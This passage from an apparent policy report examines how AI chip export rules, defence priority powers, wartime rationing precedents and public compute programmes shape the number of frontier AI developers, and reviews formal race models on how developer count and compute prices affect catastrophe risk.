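Opponents argue that the controls also create new suppliers. A former congressman writes in Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026) that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier, and blames American restrictions for giving it the opening. These figures don't measure the chips' speed, and Beijing was pushing companies towards domestic chips anyway. Still, if Huawei can make more chips, American rules will have less influence over how many Chinese developers survive.

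### Serving American or defence buyers first

The January rule already gives weak priority to American customers, since a seller must show that these customers have enough chips before it supplies China. The GAIN AI Act would have gone further by requiring sellers to offer AI chips to American companies before selling them to China. Senators Jim Banks and Elizabeth Warren sponsored it, and the Senate passed it in October 2025 as part of the annual defence bill. Congress removed it from the final version amid White House opposition, according to Newsmax's *GOP Rift* (2026).

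On 3 December 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee that the most advanced chips should go to American companies. Nvidia had led the lobbying against a bill to that effect, and when Banks asked why, Huang answered that he did not know its details. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, reports the exchange and the progress of three other bills, which congressional leaders have agreed to attach to this year's defence package. Those bills are likely to pass, because Congress has approved the package every year for half a century, but on 4 December they were still proposals.

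| Measure | Status on 4 December 2026 | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| H200 rule | In force since January 2026 | Allows licensed sales to China if US supply is sufficient |
| Remote-access rule | Issued November 2026, with 90 days for existing hosts to get licences | Limits the chips Chinese companies can rent abroad |
| AI Diffusion Rule | Rescinded, never enforced | Would have restricted exports to most of the world |
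| GAIN AI Act | Dropped from the defence bill in 2025 | Would have let US companies buy first |
| AI Overwatch Act | Proposed | Would block Blackwell-class sales to China for at least 18 months |
| Chip Security Act | Proposed | Would require a way to track exported chips |
| Match Act | Proposed | Would further limit sales of chipmaking tools to China |

A law like the GAIN AI Act would leave foreign developers with less compute but might not give small American ones any more, because it puts American buyers ahead of foreign ones without changing the order among Americans. In the earlier example, suppliers have 100 new units and give 60 to the two leaders. Suppose small American developers and foreign buyers get 20 each. If American buyers came first and the leaders wanted no more than 60, the small developers could have up to 40 and the foreign buyers might get none. If the leaders wanted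 80 and suppliers still served them first, the leaders would take the 20 units that would have gone abroad, and the small developers would still get 20. The second case is closer to the truth, since in 2026 Anthropic was so short of chips that it asked its rivals for help.

The Defense Production Act of 1950 gives the government a stronger power. The government or one of its contractors can place a "rated" order, which a supplier must accept and must fill before ordinary orders if that is necessary to deliver on time. The supplier passes the rating on to its own suppliers. The president can also allocate a material across the civilian market, but only after finding that it is scarce and essential to national defence, and that the government could not otherwise meet defence needs without seriously disrupting normal supply. Congress grants these powers for limited periods. Its 2018 renewal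 ran until September 2025, so using them now depends on later extensions.

A rated order would require Nvidia to supply the Pentagon first, though it would not bind TSMC's factories in Taiwan. It would help developers that work for the government. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, four of the five developers with the most compute. If those contracts had been rated, these four companies, which are the least likely to leave the frontier, would have moved further ahead in the queue for chips.

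### Wartime rationing

The act's priority system descends from the controls of the Second World War, when the US government rationed steel, copper and aluminium. From June to December 1940, the Army and Navy awarded more than $11 billion in prime contracts, of which 60 percent went to 20 firms and 86.4 percent to only 100, according to the official history quoted in Acquisition Talk's *Neglect of small business at the start of WWII* (2020). Procurement officers were personally responsible for each contract and thought a large firm more likely to deliver on time. A cloud company that asks a startup for a guarantor is similarly worried that a small firm may not meet its commitments.

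During the Second World War, the US government distributed scarce metal through its contracts. Fourteen government agencies each divided their allotment among their prime contractors, who passed some of it to subcontractors (U.S. Naval Institute, 1943). A small firm without a prime contract therefore depended on a larger one for its steel, as a small laboratory now depends on a cloud company for its chips. In May 1942 Philip Reed of General Electric, then at the War Production Board, suggested closing small firms and moving their workers, tools and materials to large plants, while the government paid the closed companies' fixed costs. Heath's *American War Mobilization and the Use of Small Manufacturers, 1939-1943* (1972) describes this proposal and concludes that big business got the largest share of both contracts and raw materials, despite the efforts of small firms' allies in Congress.

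Those allies had set up the Smaller War Plants Corporation in 1942 to bring small manufacturers into the war effort. Its January 1946 report, *Economic concentration and world war II*, is the usual source for what happened to them. According to Heath's account of the report, firms with fewer than 500 employees accounted for 52 percent of manufacturing in 1939 and 32 percent in 1944. The second figure may be too low. When Senator James Murray presented the report, he said that 2 percent of companies had 62 percent of manufacturing employment, which would leave 38 percent for the rest. Time magazine reported then that the 250 largest corporations operated $38.5 billion worth of manufacturing facilities in 1944, two-thirds of the national total. The government had paid for $8.9 billion of that, and the companies held options to buy it.

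Whether rationing caused the shift is disputed. Kwon, Ma and Zimmermann's *100 Years of Rising Corporate Concentration* (2024) found that American manufacturing grew more concentrated for most of the century, so some of the wartime rise might have happened anyway. Reichardt's *Industrial Concentration and World War II* (1975) found that government purchasing did not increase concentration in the aircraft industry. Kaen's *World War II prime defence contractors* (2011) compared the share prices of the main contractors with those of other firms in their industries and found little evidence that the government had favoured them. But contractors could have become larger without becoming unusually profitable, and size is what matters for the number of surviving firms.

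Some wartime orders helped small firms. In 1942 the War Production Board gave small makers of farm machinery higher quotas than large ones, which moved nearly all production away from Deere and International Harvester, according to Farm Collector. Another order reserved civilian stove production for about 250 plants owned by smaller companies, while 92 larger plants switched to war work, Time reported. These measures would be hard to copy for AI. The large stove makers could stop making stoves because the government needed them to make something else. The government has no such alternative for OpenAI, and the work it wants from frontier developers uses the same chips as their commercial products.

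The comparison fails in other ways too. During the war the government bought much of what large firms made and paid for many of their factories, whereas private customers and investors pay for most frontier AI. Washington could also ration steel from mills on its own soil. Some of the concentration proved temporary. Time noted that the sale of surplus plants had already made industries such as aluminium less concentrated, and that the country had gained 400,000 new firms in two years. A stove maker could resume production in 1945 with much the same equipment, but a laboratory that went without chips for four years would find its methods and remaining hardware obsolete.

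### Choosing the companies

An export licence names its buyer, so the American government was choosing among Chinese companies when it cleared ten of them to buy H200 chips. Engadget lists six of the ten, all very large: Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance, JD.com, Lenovo and Foxconn. Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek are not among these six. If the ten had received their chips, a smaller laboratory might have had to rent computing power from Alibaba or Tencent, which also develop models.

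Beijing then added its own limits on who could buy. In January Chinese officials told some technology companies that they would approve H200 purchases only in special circumstances, such as university research, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Allows Nvidia To Send Advanced AI Chips To China With Restrictions* (2026), which relays The Information. They were also considering requiring buyers to take a certain proportion of Chinese chips. In May Engadget reported that companies had withdrawn from purchases after official guidance, and that Beijing feared chips routed through the United States might contain hidden vulnerabilities. The restrictions had exceptions, since large internet companies did get their 10,000 or so chips each later in the year. In the short run this policy leaves Chinese developers with less compute than Washington would allow them. It also gives Huawei reliable customers,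 which could mean more chips for all Chinese developers later.

The United States also influences which companies get chips in third countries. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the November rule requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts companies headquartered in the United States as long as they report every month. Microsoft can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian cloud company can. Local developers may end up renting compute from the same few American hyperscalers that already decide who gets chips elsewhere.

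Draft US export rules from March 2026, which have not become law, would have raised costs for foreign competitors by requiring anyone ordering 200,000 or more of Nvidia's GB300s to invest in American data centres. The United Arab Emirates had already accepted similar terms, putting a dollar into American infrastructure for each dollar it spent at home. Tom's Hardware's *New Commerce Department AI export rules could be seismic change for CSPs* describes this as effectively doubling the price of the hardware. In the entry model, such terms increase the fixed cost *F* for foreign developers. Most countries that might want their own frontier developer cannot afford these terms, unlike a Gulf state with a sovereign wealth fund.

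### Buying compute for public use

Governments also buy or rent accelerators and share them among researchers and companies. The table compares some of the largest programmes with OpenAI, which had 1.74 million H100-equivalents in December 2025 according to Epoch AI's median estimate. The programmes' chip counts come from announcements by governments and their suppliers in 2025, and each Blackwell chip counts as about 2.3 H100s.

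| Programme | Chips | H100-equivalents | Relative to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK: Isambard-AI, Bristol | 5,448 GH200s | 5,400 | 0.3% |
| EU: JUPITER, Jülich | about 24,000 GH200s | 24,000 | 1.4% |
| India: IndiaAI shared pool | about 38,000 of various types | 38,000 if all were H100s | 2.2% |
| UK: public research compute, 2030 target | 20 times the 2025 level | about 110,000 | 6% |
| EU: one planned "gigafactory" | about 100,000 | 230,000 if Blackwell | 13% |
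| US: Solstice, planned for Argonne National Laboratory | 100,000 Blackwells | 230,000 | 13% |

None of these could sustain a frontier competitor. Solstice would come closest. If OpenAI split its 2025 compute evenly between research and inference, Solstice would have about a quarter of what OpenAI used for research. But Solstice is meant for scientists in many fields, and forecasters expect OpenAI's data centres to roughly triple in power during 2026. The European Union hopes to build up to five gigafactories, which together would have about two-thirds of OpenAI's 2025 compute. But they would be in different countries under different operators, and the €20 billion the EU plans to raise for them is less than half of what OpenAI expected to spend on compute in 2026.

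Public machines are large enough to train smaller models. Isambard-AI could complete a final training run the size of Kimi K2.5's in a month if it did nothing else. In 2025 India gave the startup Sarvam AI the use of 4,096 H100s for six months, or about 18 million chip-hours, which is enough for four such runs and some experiments. Sarvam didn't need a three-year contract or a 30 percent deposit to get them. For an open-weight developer like Arcee, an allocation of that size could determine whether it trains another model at all. It would not be enough for the far larger number of experiments that frontier developers run, or for serving millions of users afterwards.

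When governments buy computing capacity, they can also take chips from the developers they mean to help. India mostly subsidises capacity that private cloud companies already offer, so in a shortage a grant to one startup can make another wait longer. A subsidy lowers the price but does not shorten the wait, as the Indian startups with free cloud credits found.

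## What race models say about having fewer developers

The argument for having fewer frontier developers comes largely from race models, which are formal models where competitors trade safety for a better chance of being first. If developers cut corners because they fear a rival will beat them, having fewer rivals should make them more careful. Most of these models partly support that argument, but their results differ on whether two developers are safer than five. The developers that a shortage would drive out first may also be the ones whose departure would affect safety least.

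### How the leader's margin sets its safety

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, which is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, whatever safety levels the losers chose.

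A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*. Here *e* is enmity, or how much worse the team considers a rival's success than its own. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose every team knows every other team's capability, which is the public-information case. The leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ and chooses safety *s*. To overtake it, the runner-up must cut its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, and its AI would then succeed with about that probability. If it lets the leader win instead, it gets 1 − *e* with probability *s*. It therefore holds back as long as

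*s* − Δ ≤ (1 − *e*)*s*

which rearranges to

*s* ≤ Δ/*e*

The leader chooses the highest safety level that still wins the race. That level is its lead divided by enmity (Δ/*e*), or complete safety if its lead is larger than *e*. With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.5, for example, the leader's safety is 0.6. The runner-up could win by cutting its own safety to 0.3, but its expected payoff would then be 0.3, the same as it expects from losing (0.5 × 0.6). If enmity were 1, the leader's safety would be only 0.3, and the risk of disaster would be 70 percent.

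More teams make a close runner-up more likely. When *n* capabilities fall at random over a range μ, the average gap between the top two is μ/(*n* + 1). If μ is no wider than *e*, the average disaster risk is therefore

1 − μ/[*e*(*n* + 1)]

At μ = *e* = 1, the formula gives an average risk of 67 percent for two teams, 75 percent for three and 83 percent for five. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) uses the same formula. These values of μ and *e* are extreme, because a team with no capability could drop every precaution and tie with the most capable team possible, if that team were fully safe. When μ is greater than *e*, the leader is sometimes far enough ahead to take every precaution, and the average risk is lower.

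The formula does not apply to a single team, because it has no runner-up. A single team would choose complete safety, since the only drawback of safety in this model is slower development. The largest reduction in risk therefore comes from going from two teams to one.

### When teams know less about each other

Armstrong and colleagues also consider teams that know nobody's capability, including their own. Each of the *n* teams then has a 1/*n* chance of winning. Cutting safety by a small amount *ε* raises a team's chance of winning by *ε*/μ, and winning is worth *se* more than losing. The cut also raises the chance of disaster by *ε* if the team wins, so the expected loss is *ε*/*n*. The gain and loss balance at a safety level of *s* = μ/(*en*). With more teams, each takes more risk because it is more likely to lose, and its own carelessness does harm only if it wins.

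In a third version, each team knows only its own capability, *x*, and chooses safety *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), up to a maximum of 1. The table gives the average risk of disaster in all three versions, calculated from the paper's formulas. In the last two columns, capability varies much more widely and enmity is lower, so choosing less safety helps a team less.

| What each team knows | 2 teams (μ = 1, *e* = 1) | 5 teams (μ = 1, *e* = 1) | 2 teams (μ = 5, *e* = 0.5) | 5 teams (μ = 5, *e* = 0.5) |
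|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 83% | 3.0% | 1.3% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 83% | 9.7% | 22% |

Five teams are safer than two in only one of these cases, when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot. Only weak teams take risks under those conditions, and the winner is less likely to be weak when there are five teams. In the other cases, adding teams increases the risk unless it is already zero.

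The public-information case seems closest to frontier AI in 2026. Developers can test each other's models as soon as they come out, so they know roughly where their rivals stand, although a developer may not release its best model. Armstrong and colleagues wrote in 2013 that researchers effectively did not know even their own position, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build.

### It matters who leaves

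The formula compares two teams drawn at random with five teams drawn at random, whereas a shortage would probably remove the weakest existing developers. This makes a large difference in the public-information case because the runner-up is the only rival that affects the leader's safety. In the five-team example, where the average risk is 83 percent, removing the three weakest teams leaves the gap between the top two unchanged, so the risk stays at 83 percent.

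If the runner-up left instead, the third-place team would become the leader's nearest rival. The average lead would double from 1/6 to 1/3, and the risk would fall to 67 percent. A merger of the top two teams would reduce the risk at least as much. But the top two developers are the least likely to leave because of a shortage, since they have the longest contracts and the most revenue.

Consolidation can also narrow the gap between the strongest competitors. SpaceXAI's lease of compute to Anthropic, for example, reduced the effective number of developers but brought Anthropic's compute closer to that of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, the two developers with more. If compute is a rough guide to capability, the field became more concentrated without the leader gaining any margin for safety.

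Lowering enmity could reduce risk as much as having fewer teams. With μ = 1 and five teams, halving enmity from 1 to 0.5 reduces the risk from 83 to 67 percent, the same as going from five random teams to two. Bova and colleagues study a windfall clause, in which developers promise to give away a large share of any enormous profits from AI, so a loser has less to regret. If the winner gave half its profits to causes that every team valued as much as its own success, effective enmity would halve.

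Investments and leases might also reduce enmity. Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, so they would share in its success even if their own models lost. SpaceX's interest in Anthropic's success might end with its lease. But the shortage also gave Meta a chance to withhold chips from a rival, so the shortage could either increase or reduce enmity.

### Why two developers might be the worst number

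*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) reaches the opposite conclusion about having many developers. In its model, each of *N* developers decides how tightly to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions make the technology more powerful but might push it past an unknown threshold, causing a catastrophe for everyone. A single system past the threshold is enough to cause the catastrophe, so the danger depends on the least cautious developer.

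A catastrophe is worth −1 to each developer, losing the competition 0, and winning π. A more powerful system improves a developer's chance of winning, and α measures how strongly. When all developers have the same restrictions, Polborn's equilibrium condition makes the pressure to loosen them proportional to

α(*N* − 1)π / [*N*(*N* + π)]

The pressure is zero with a single developer. If the benefit of winning is a tenth as large as the harm from a catastrophe (π = 0.1), the pressure is highest with two developers and about a third lower with five. In a large field, a slightly more powerful system is less likely to change who wins.

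Polborn's claim that two is the worst number of developers holds only if π, the value of winning relative to the cost of a catastrophe, is fairly low. At π = 1, the pressure is the same with two developers as with three. At π = 3, it is highest with three, and the same with two as with five. A founder who values winning far more than avoiding catastrophe would therefore be most dangerous when there are somewhat more than two developers.

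Polborn's result differs from Armstrong and colleagues' because the two models make different assumptions about whose AI can cause the disaster. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, only the winner's AI can, so a team with many rivals gives less weight to the harm its carelessness might do. In Polborn's, every developer's system is in use, and a developer that loosens its restrictions endangers itself whether or not it wins. Several developers run frontier models side by side today, as in Polborn's model. The single-winner assumption would fit better if the first developer to reach some level of capability could stop everyone else.

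Polborn also finds that all developers end up with the same restrictions, and that the developer that most wants to win alone determines how safe those restrictions can be. If the others were more careful, they would fall behind without making a catastrophe less likely. If a shortage drove out a cautious developer, the one that most wants to win would still determine how safe the restrictions could be, and it might face more pressure because the field would be smaller. If α is high enough, every developer drops all restrictions, even when winning is worth very little to them.

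### Dividing a fixed pool of resources

A year later, Polborn and two colleagues published a model in which more competitors do increase the danger. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) describes firms racing to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe but slows the firm down.

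Suppose the industry has 100 units of compute. Two firms with 50 units each might use 30 for speed and 20 for safety, for industry totals of 60 and 40. Four firms with 25 units each might use 20 for speed and only 5 for safety, for totals of 80 and 20. These numbers are invented, but the paper's main result about the number of firms is that having more of them shifts compute from safety to speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe.

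Giving each firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner, but the effect on safety depends on the number of firms. The critical market size is the number of firms at which the expected payoff from achieving AGI changes from positive to negative. Extra resources can make AGI safer when there are fewer firms than this, because firms put some of those resources into safety, but they make AGI more dangerous when there are more.

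A simplified example shows how firms can end up in a race they expect to lose from. Suppose AGI has a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe that costs every firm 20, and otherwise the winner gains 20. With *n* equal firms, each expects

0.8 × 20/*n* − 0.2 × 20 = 16/*n* − 4

With three firms in the race, each expects to gain 1.3. With four, the critical size, each expects to break even, and with five, each expects to lose 0.8. But a firm that left the group of five would still face the 20 percent risk from the other four and would expect to lose 4, so it stays in the race. The University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of the three economists work, quotes Dziuda as saying that firms race "because other firms are racing".

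The example keeps the risk constant, but in the paper it rises with the number of firms. The paper's abstract and the school's account define the critical size only by the sign of the expected payoff, without a formula or a number, so they cannot show whether today's five leading developers are above or below it.

A shortage reduces the total supply of chips and perhaps also the number of firms. If the field is above the critical size and nobody leaves, giving each firm fewer chips delays AGI and makes it less dangerous. Below the critical size, it still delays AGI but can make it more dangerous, because firms have fewer resources for safety. A shortage could therefore make the field safer at first by removing competitors, then less safe by leaving the remaining firms with too few chips. Dziuda suggests policies that first limit the number of competitors and then give those that remain enough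 resources for both safety and progress.

### What each laboratory ignores

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) quantifies a similar race. The race covers a takeoff period, which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory decides what share of its compute to devote to making models more capable, always devotes 5 percent to safety research, and uses the rest to serve customers.

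Going slower gives safety knowledge more time to accumulate, which makes all later models less dangerous, but it also exposes people for longer to the models that already exist. Gan measures danger by the cumulative hazard *H*. The probability of catastrophe is 1 − exp(−*H*), so a hazard of 1.39 corresponds to a probability of 75 percent. He calls the reduction in hazard from one more month of delay the value of a month, *V*.

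When *N* laboratories work at the same pace, each contributes 1/*N* of the hazard. If one delays by a month, total hazard therefore falls by only *V*/*N*. The laboratory also has to wait longer for its profits, which costs it *r* a month, and it becomes less likely to win a commercial prize for leading the market. That loss is κ(*N* − 1)π/*N*, where κ measures how much a head start improves the odds and π is now the prize's share of the industry's total value. A laboratory accepts the delay only if *V*/*N* is at least as large as both costs together, or

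*V* ≥ *Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π

If the laboratories decided jointly, they would delay whenever *V* was at least *r*, because they would count the whole hazard and one of them would win the prize anyway. Gan sets *r* at 0.25 percent a month. For three competing laboratories, the threshold is 8.3 percent, and the prize accounts for 7.5 percentage points of that. Each would therefore refuse a delay that reduced the hazard by, say, 5 percentage points a month, even though all three would be better off delaying together.

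The table shows the thresholds and outcomes for different numbers of laboratories. The prize is three times the value each laboratory has without it.

| Laboratories | Threshold (% a month) | Compute spent on capability | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0 | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| 3 | 8.3 | 50% | 18.0 months | 75% |
| 4 | 10.6 | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
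| 5 | 12.5 | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

With a single laboratory, the threshold falls to *r*, the takeoff period is 69 months and the chance of catastrophe is 6 percent, the same as under a rule that binds everyone. As in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, going from two competitors to one reduces the danger far more than going from five to two. A single developer is safest in Armstrong's, Polborn's and Gan's models, but a shortage that left OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in business would not reduce the field to one.

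The probabilities illustrate Gan's assumptions and are not forecasts. Gan took the 75 percent for three laboratories, along with the 18 months, from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and then chose κ so that three laboratories would spend half their compute on capability. The model produces only the change in probability when a laboratory joins or leaves, and that change depends heavily on κ. If a head start counted for half as much, the risk with three laboratories would be 49 percent, slightly lower than the table's figure for two.

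Gan also tests a lower starting risk of 25 percent for three laboratories. If they decided jointly, the risk would fall to 3.8 percent, so competition would add about 21 percentage points, compared with 69 in the main version. The prize also matters less at this lower starting risk. In the main version, removing the prize contest cuts the risk from 75 to 12 percent, even though each laboratory still ignores most of the hazard. Making each laboratory count all the hazard from its own research, while it still competes for the prize, cuts the risk only to 33 percent. When the starting risk is 25 percent, the ignored hazard explains slightly more than half of the 21-point difference on average.

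### More laboratories, less effort from each

The table divides a given hazard among however many laboratories there are, so adding one does not add danger unless they all speed up. Gan also tries the more natural assumption that each laboratory's research brings its own danger. The condition for three laboratories is the same as before, but the threshold for *N* of them becomes

*V* ≥ 3*r* + 3κ(1 − 1/*N*)π

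The fraction of the hazard that a laboratory ignores no longer grows with *N*. Each laboratory's share of the prize shrinks as rivals enter, so at some point more rivals give it less reason to hurry. With Gan's numbers, the threshold is 7.5 percent for two laboratories, 8.3 for three, 8.0 for four and 7.5 for five, so each of five laboratories works no harder than each of two would.

More laboratories still mean more total danger in all the cases Gan calculated. Five laboratories produce 2.5 times as much hazard as two working at the same pace. If two had a 55 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, five would have about an 86 percent chance. Having fewer laboratories therefore helps partly because fewer dangerous systems exist, even if the remaining laboratories compete just as intensely. This benefit would be smaller if the laboratories that left had been well behind the frontier, because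 their systems would have posed less danger.

### Where a departing laboratory's chips go

Gan assumes that each laboratory has its own compute, so the total rises when a laboratory enters and falls when one leaves. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues assume a fixed total, so a departing firm's chips go to the others. If SpaceXAI had closed at the end of 2025, the four other leading developers would have had 5.5 million H100-equivalents between them under Gan's assumption and 6.1 million under a fixed total. Each would have had about 11 percent more in the second case if they had divided SpaceXAI's chips in proportion to what they already had.

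A fixed pool of compute shared by all laboratories describes a shortage better, when other buyers are waiting for any chips that become free. Fixed compute per laboratory fits a market in which a newcomer can order new chips without taking them from anyone else. Even in a shortage, the pool is not completely fixed. A departing laboratory's chips might go to a bank or a video service, and the leading laboratories might outbid such companies for more chips. New supply also arrives every year, though buyers have usually reserved it.

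In Gan's model, going from three laboratories to two doesn't change the risk if the total amount of compute is fixed. A laboratory's pace of progress depends on its compute multiplied by the share it spends on capability, while its safety learning depends only on the share it spends on safety. If one laboratory drops out and the other two each take half of its chips, each has 1.5 times as much compute. Each can then keep the same pace with two-thirds of the share, and has no reason to go faster. It spends 7 percent on capability instead of 11 and gives the rest to customers, and the risk stays at 53 percent.

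In a larger field, the extra chips would speed up the race. When there are four or five laboratories, they already spend the maximum of 95 percent on capability and would like to spend more. If one of five left and the others divided its chips, the takeoff period would shorten from 14.6 to about 13.5 months under Gan's formula for arrival dates. Losing a laboratory would slightly raise the risk in this case, unlike in the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues.

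These results depend on Gan's unrealistic assumption that laboratories gain nothing from serving customers. Still, they show that the effect of having fewer laboratories can reverse if the chips of a laboratory that drops out are still used in the race.

### If every laboratory published at once

In Gan's model, the race would end even with the same number of laboratories if every laboratory published all its capability findings immediately. They would all work from the same frontier, so going faster would not improve any laboratory's chance of winning the prize. Each laboratory's research would also bring forward everyone's arrival date and increase the shared hazard in the same proportion, so the laboratory would weigh the full danger of going faster against the full gain in time. Each would choose the pace that suited them all, and the risk would fall to about 6 percent.

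Today's open-weight releases fall far short of this, because the leaders keep their methods secret and published weights do not reveal all the experiments or data behind a model. Gan notes that even a short delay in publishing gives a laboratory a head start of the same length, and that keeping research private restores more of the race. Foreign laboratories could also use the published findings, a possibility his model leaves out.

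If scarce compute led more open-weight developers to close their models, the field would move further from this ideal. The direct effect on the race would probably be small, however, because those developers are not in the lead. A leader that began publishing everything would affect the race far more, but it would give up its advantage unless the other leaders did the same.

### Releasing too early or too late

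Competition can also affect when firms release models they have already built. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, consider two firms that can release an AI system now or test it first and perhaps release it later. Testing only imperfectly indicates whether the system is safe, while releasing it shows this for certain. If the system turns out to be unsafe, the firm can withdraw it, but only after it has done harm.

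The firm that releases first gains a larger share of the market, so it may release earlier than the two firms would have chosen together, especially when the advantage of going first is large. Premature release is also more likely when the two systems have similar flaws, because if one is safe, the other is more likely to be safe too. A firm gains most from releasing early when both systems are safe, since its rival then has a working product that would otherwise win some of those customers. Each firm may also release early only because it expects the other to do so.

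A shortage could make systems more similar, because developers that build on another firm's model to save compute inherit its flaws. Two independent developers might therefore become less cautious about releasing their systems if both came to build on the same model. But releasing first is worth less to a firm that lacks the chips to serve the customers it attracts.

Competition can also lead firms to wait too long, which Choi and colleagues call insufficient entry. Suppose a firm's system has a 30 percent chance of being unsafe, and the firm earns 10 by releasing it if it is safe but loses 30 if it is not. The firm expects to lose 2 by releasing now. But if both firms' systems have the same flaws, its rival can wait and release only if the first system proves safe. When going first brings little advantage and testing reveals little, each firm would rather let the other take the risk, so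 both may wait even though releasing would increase their combined profits.

As systems become more likely to be unsafe, the competing firms go from releasing too early to waiting too long, judged by their combined profits. At still higher risk, neither firm would release early even if they decided together. A merger could therefore delay a release or bring it forward, depending on the risk. But a delay that lowers the firms' combined profits may be better for everyone else. Choi and colleagues find that early release is usually undesirable when a catastrophe would do great harm to society, so competition that delays it would be a benefit.

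A single firm might not be cautious enough either, because it doesn't pay for all the harm it causes. Choi and colleagues find that its choice matches society's interest only when its share of the harm equals its share of the benefit. For example, a firm that would pay for a tenth of the damage from a catastrophe should receive only a tenth of the total benefit from its product. If it received half, it would be too willing to release early, even with no rival.

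## What race models say about costly and unequal compute

A developer that survives a shortage still pays more for compute, possibly more than its rivals do. It can then afford less safety work, but it also builds weaker systems, which may do less harm. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) built a race model in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* to find out which effect is larger.

### How compute becomes performance and safety

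In the model, each developer buys compute at a price *r*. It uses an amount *X*ₚ to improve its system's performance and an amount *X*ₛ to make the system safe. Performance *p* and safety *s* are

*p* = *B* × *X*ₚ^*β*

*s* = *A* × *X*ₛ^*α* / *p*^*θ*

Safety here means the odds that the developer causes no disaster. At *s* = 4, the odds are four to one, or an 80 percent chance.

| Symbol | Meaning |
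|---|---|
| *A* and *B* | How productive the developer is at safety work (*A*) and performance work (*B*) |
| *α* | How quickly safety improves with compute. At 0.5, four times the compute doubles the odds. |
| *β* | How quickly performance improves with compute, on the same scale |
| *θ* | How much better performance harms safety. At 1, doubling performance halves the odds. |

If *θ* is negative, improving performance also makes a system safer. Self-driving cars might come close to this, because few customers would buy one that performed well but was unsafe.

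A developer's chance of winning, *q*, is its share of all the developers' performance. The winner gets 1 if there is no disaster. A disaster cancels the prize and costs every developer *d*. If σ is the chance that nobody causes a disaster, each developer expects

σ*q* − (1 − σ)*d* − *r*(*X*ₚ + *X*ₛ)

In the main version, any developer's system can cause the disaster, whether or not it wins the race.

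### When a higher price improves safety

Substituting the first equation into the second gives

*s* = (*A*/*B*^*θ*) × *X*ₛ^*α* / *X*ₚ^(*θβ*)

Suppose the developers are identical, and a higher price makes them cut both uses of compute to a fraction *c* of the previous amount. This multiplies *s* by *c*^(*α* − *θβ*). Since *c* is less than 1, safety improves only if the exponent is negative, which means

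*θ* > *α*/*β*

An equal cut is the right starting point because the prize is fixed. At any given level of safety, the best budget for each use is a fixed sum of money, so doubling the price of compute halves the amount bought for each use.

If *α* and *β* are both 0.5, the threshold for *θ* is 1. Suppose two developers each start with safety odds of 4, and the price of compute quadruples. Each can now buy a quarter as much, which halves its performance. The cut in safety work alone would halve each developer's odds to 2. If *θ* is 2, halving performance then quadruples the odds to 8. If *θ* is 0.5, it raises them only 1.4-fold, to about 2.8.

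| Risk that at least one developer causes a disaster | *θ* = 2 | *θ* = 1 | *θ* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the price rise | 36% | 36% | 36% |
| Price quadruples, both uses cut equally | 21% | 36% | 45% |
| Price quadruples, developers choose a new split | 32% | 36% | 43% |

The last row gives the model's solution when developers lose only the prize in a disaster (*d* = 0). When *θ* is 2, developers move compute back to performance because their systems are safer, and safety's share falls from two-thirds to about half. When *θ* is 0.5, they move compute to safety, and its share rises from 33 to 39 percent.

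A 60 percent price rise, like the one in H100 rents over the past year, changes the risk much less. In this example, the risk would fall from 36 to 35 percent with *θ* = 2, or rise to 38 percent with *θ* = 0.5.

Jensen and colleagues don't estimate *θ*, though they think a substantial conflict between safety and performance is more likely than a small one. They cite a 2022 study in which language models became more helpful and more harmless at similar rates as they grew. If *α* and *β* are similar for frontier AI, the threshold is close to 1, but it is unclear which side developers are on.

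In Jensen and colleagues' model, developers can cut back but cannot leave, and no new ones can enter, so the model cannot by itself show the effects of consolidation. In practice, a price rise large enough to change safety much would probably also drive some developers out, which would have its own effects. Jensen and colleagues checked their claims by solving the model for many sets of parameters, but did not prove them in general.

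### Cheap compute for one developer

Suppose only one of two developers gets cheaper compute. Cloud companies regularly make such deals, and Jensen and colleagues cite OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft as an example. If the discount is small, the favoured developer buys more compute for both performance and safety. Unless *θ* is low, the extra performance adds more danger than the extra safety work removes.

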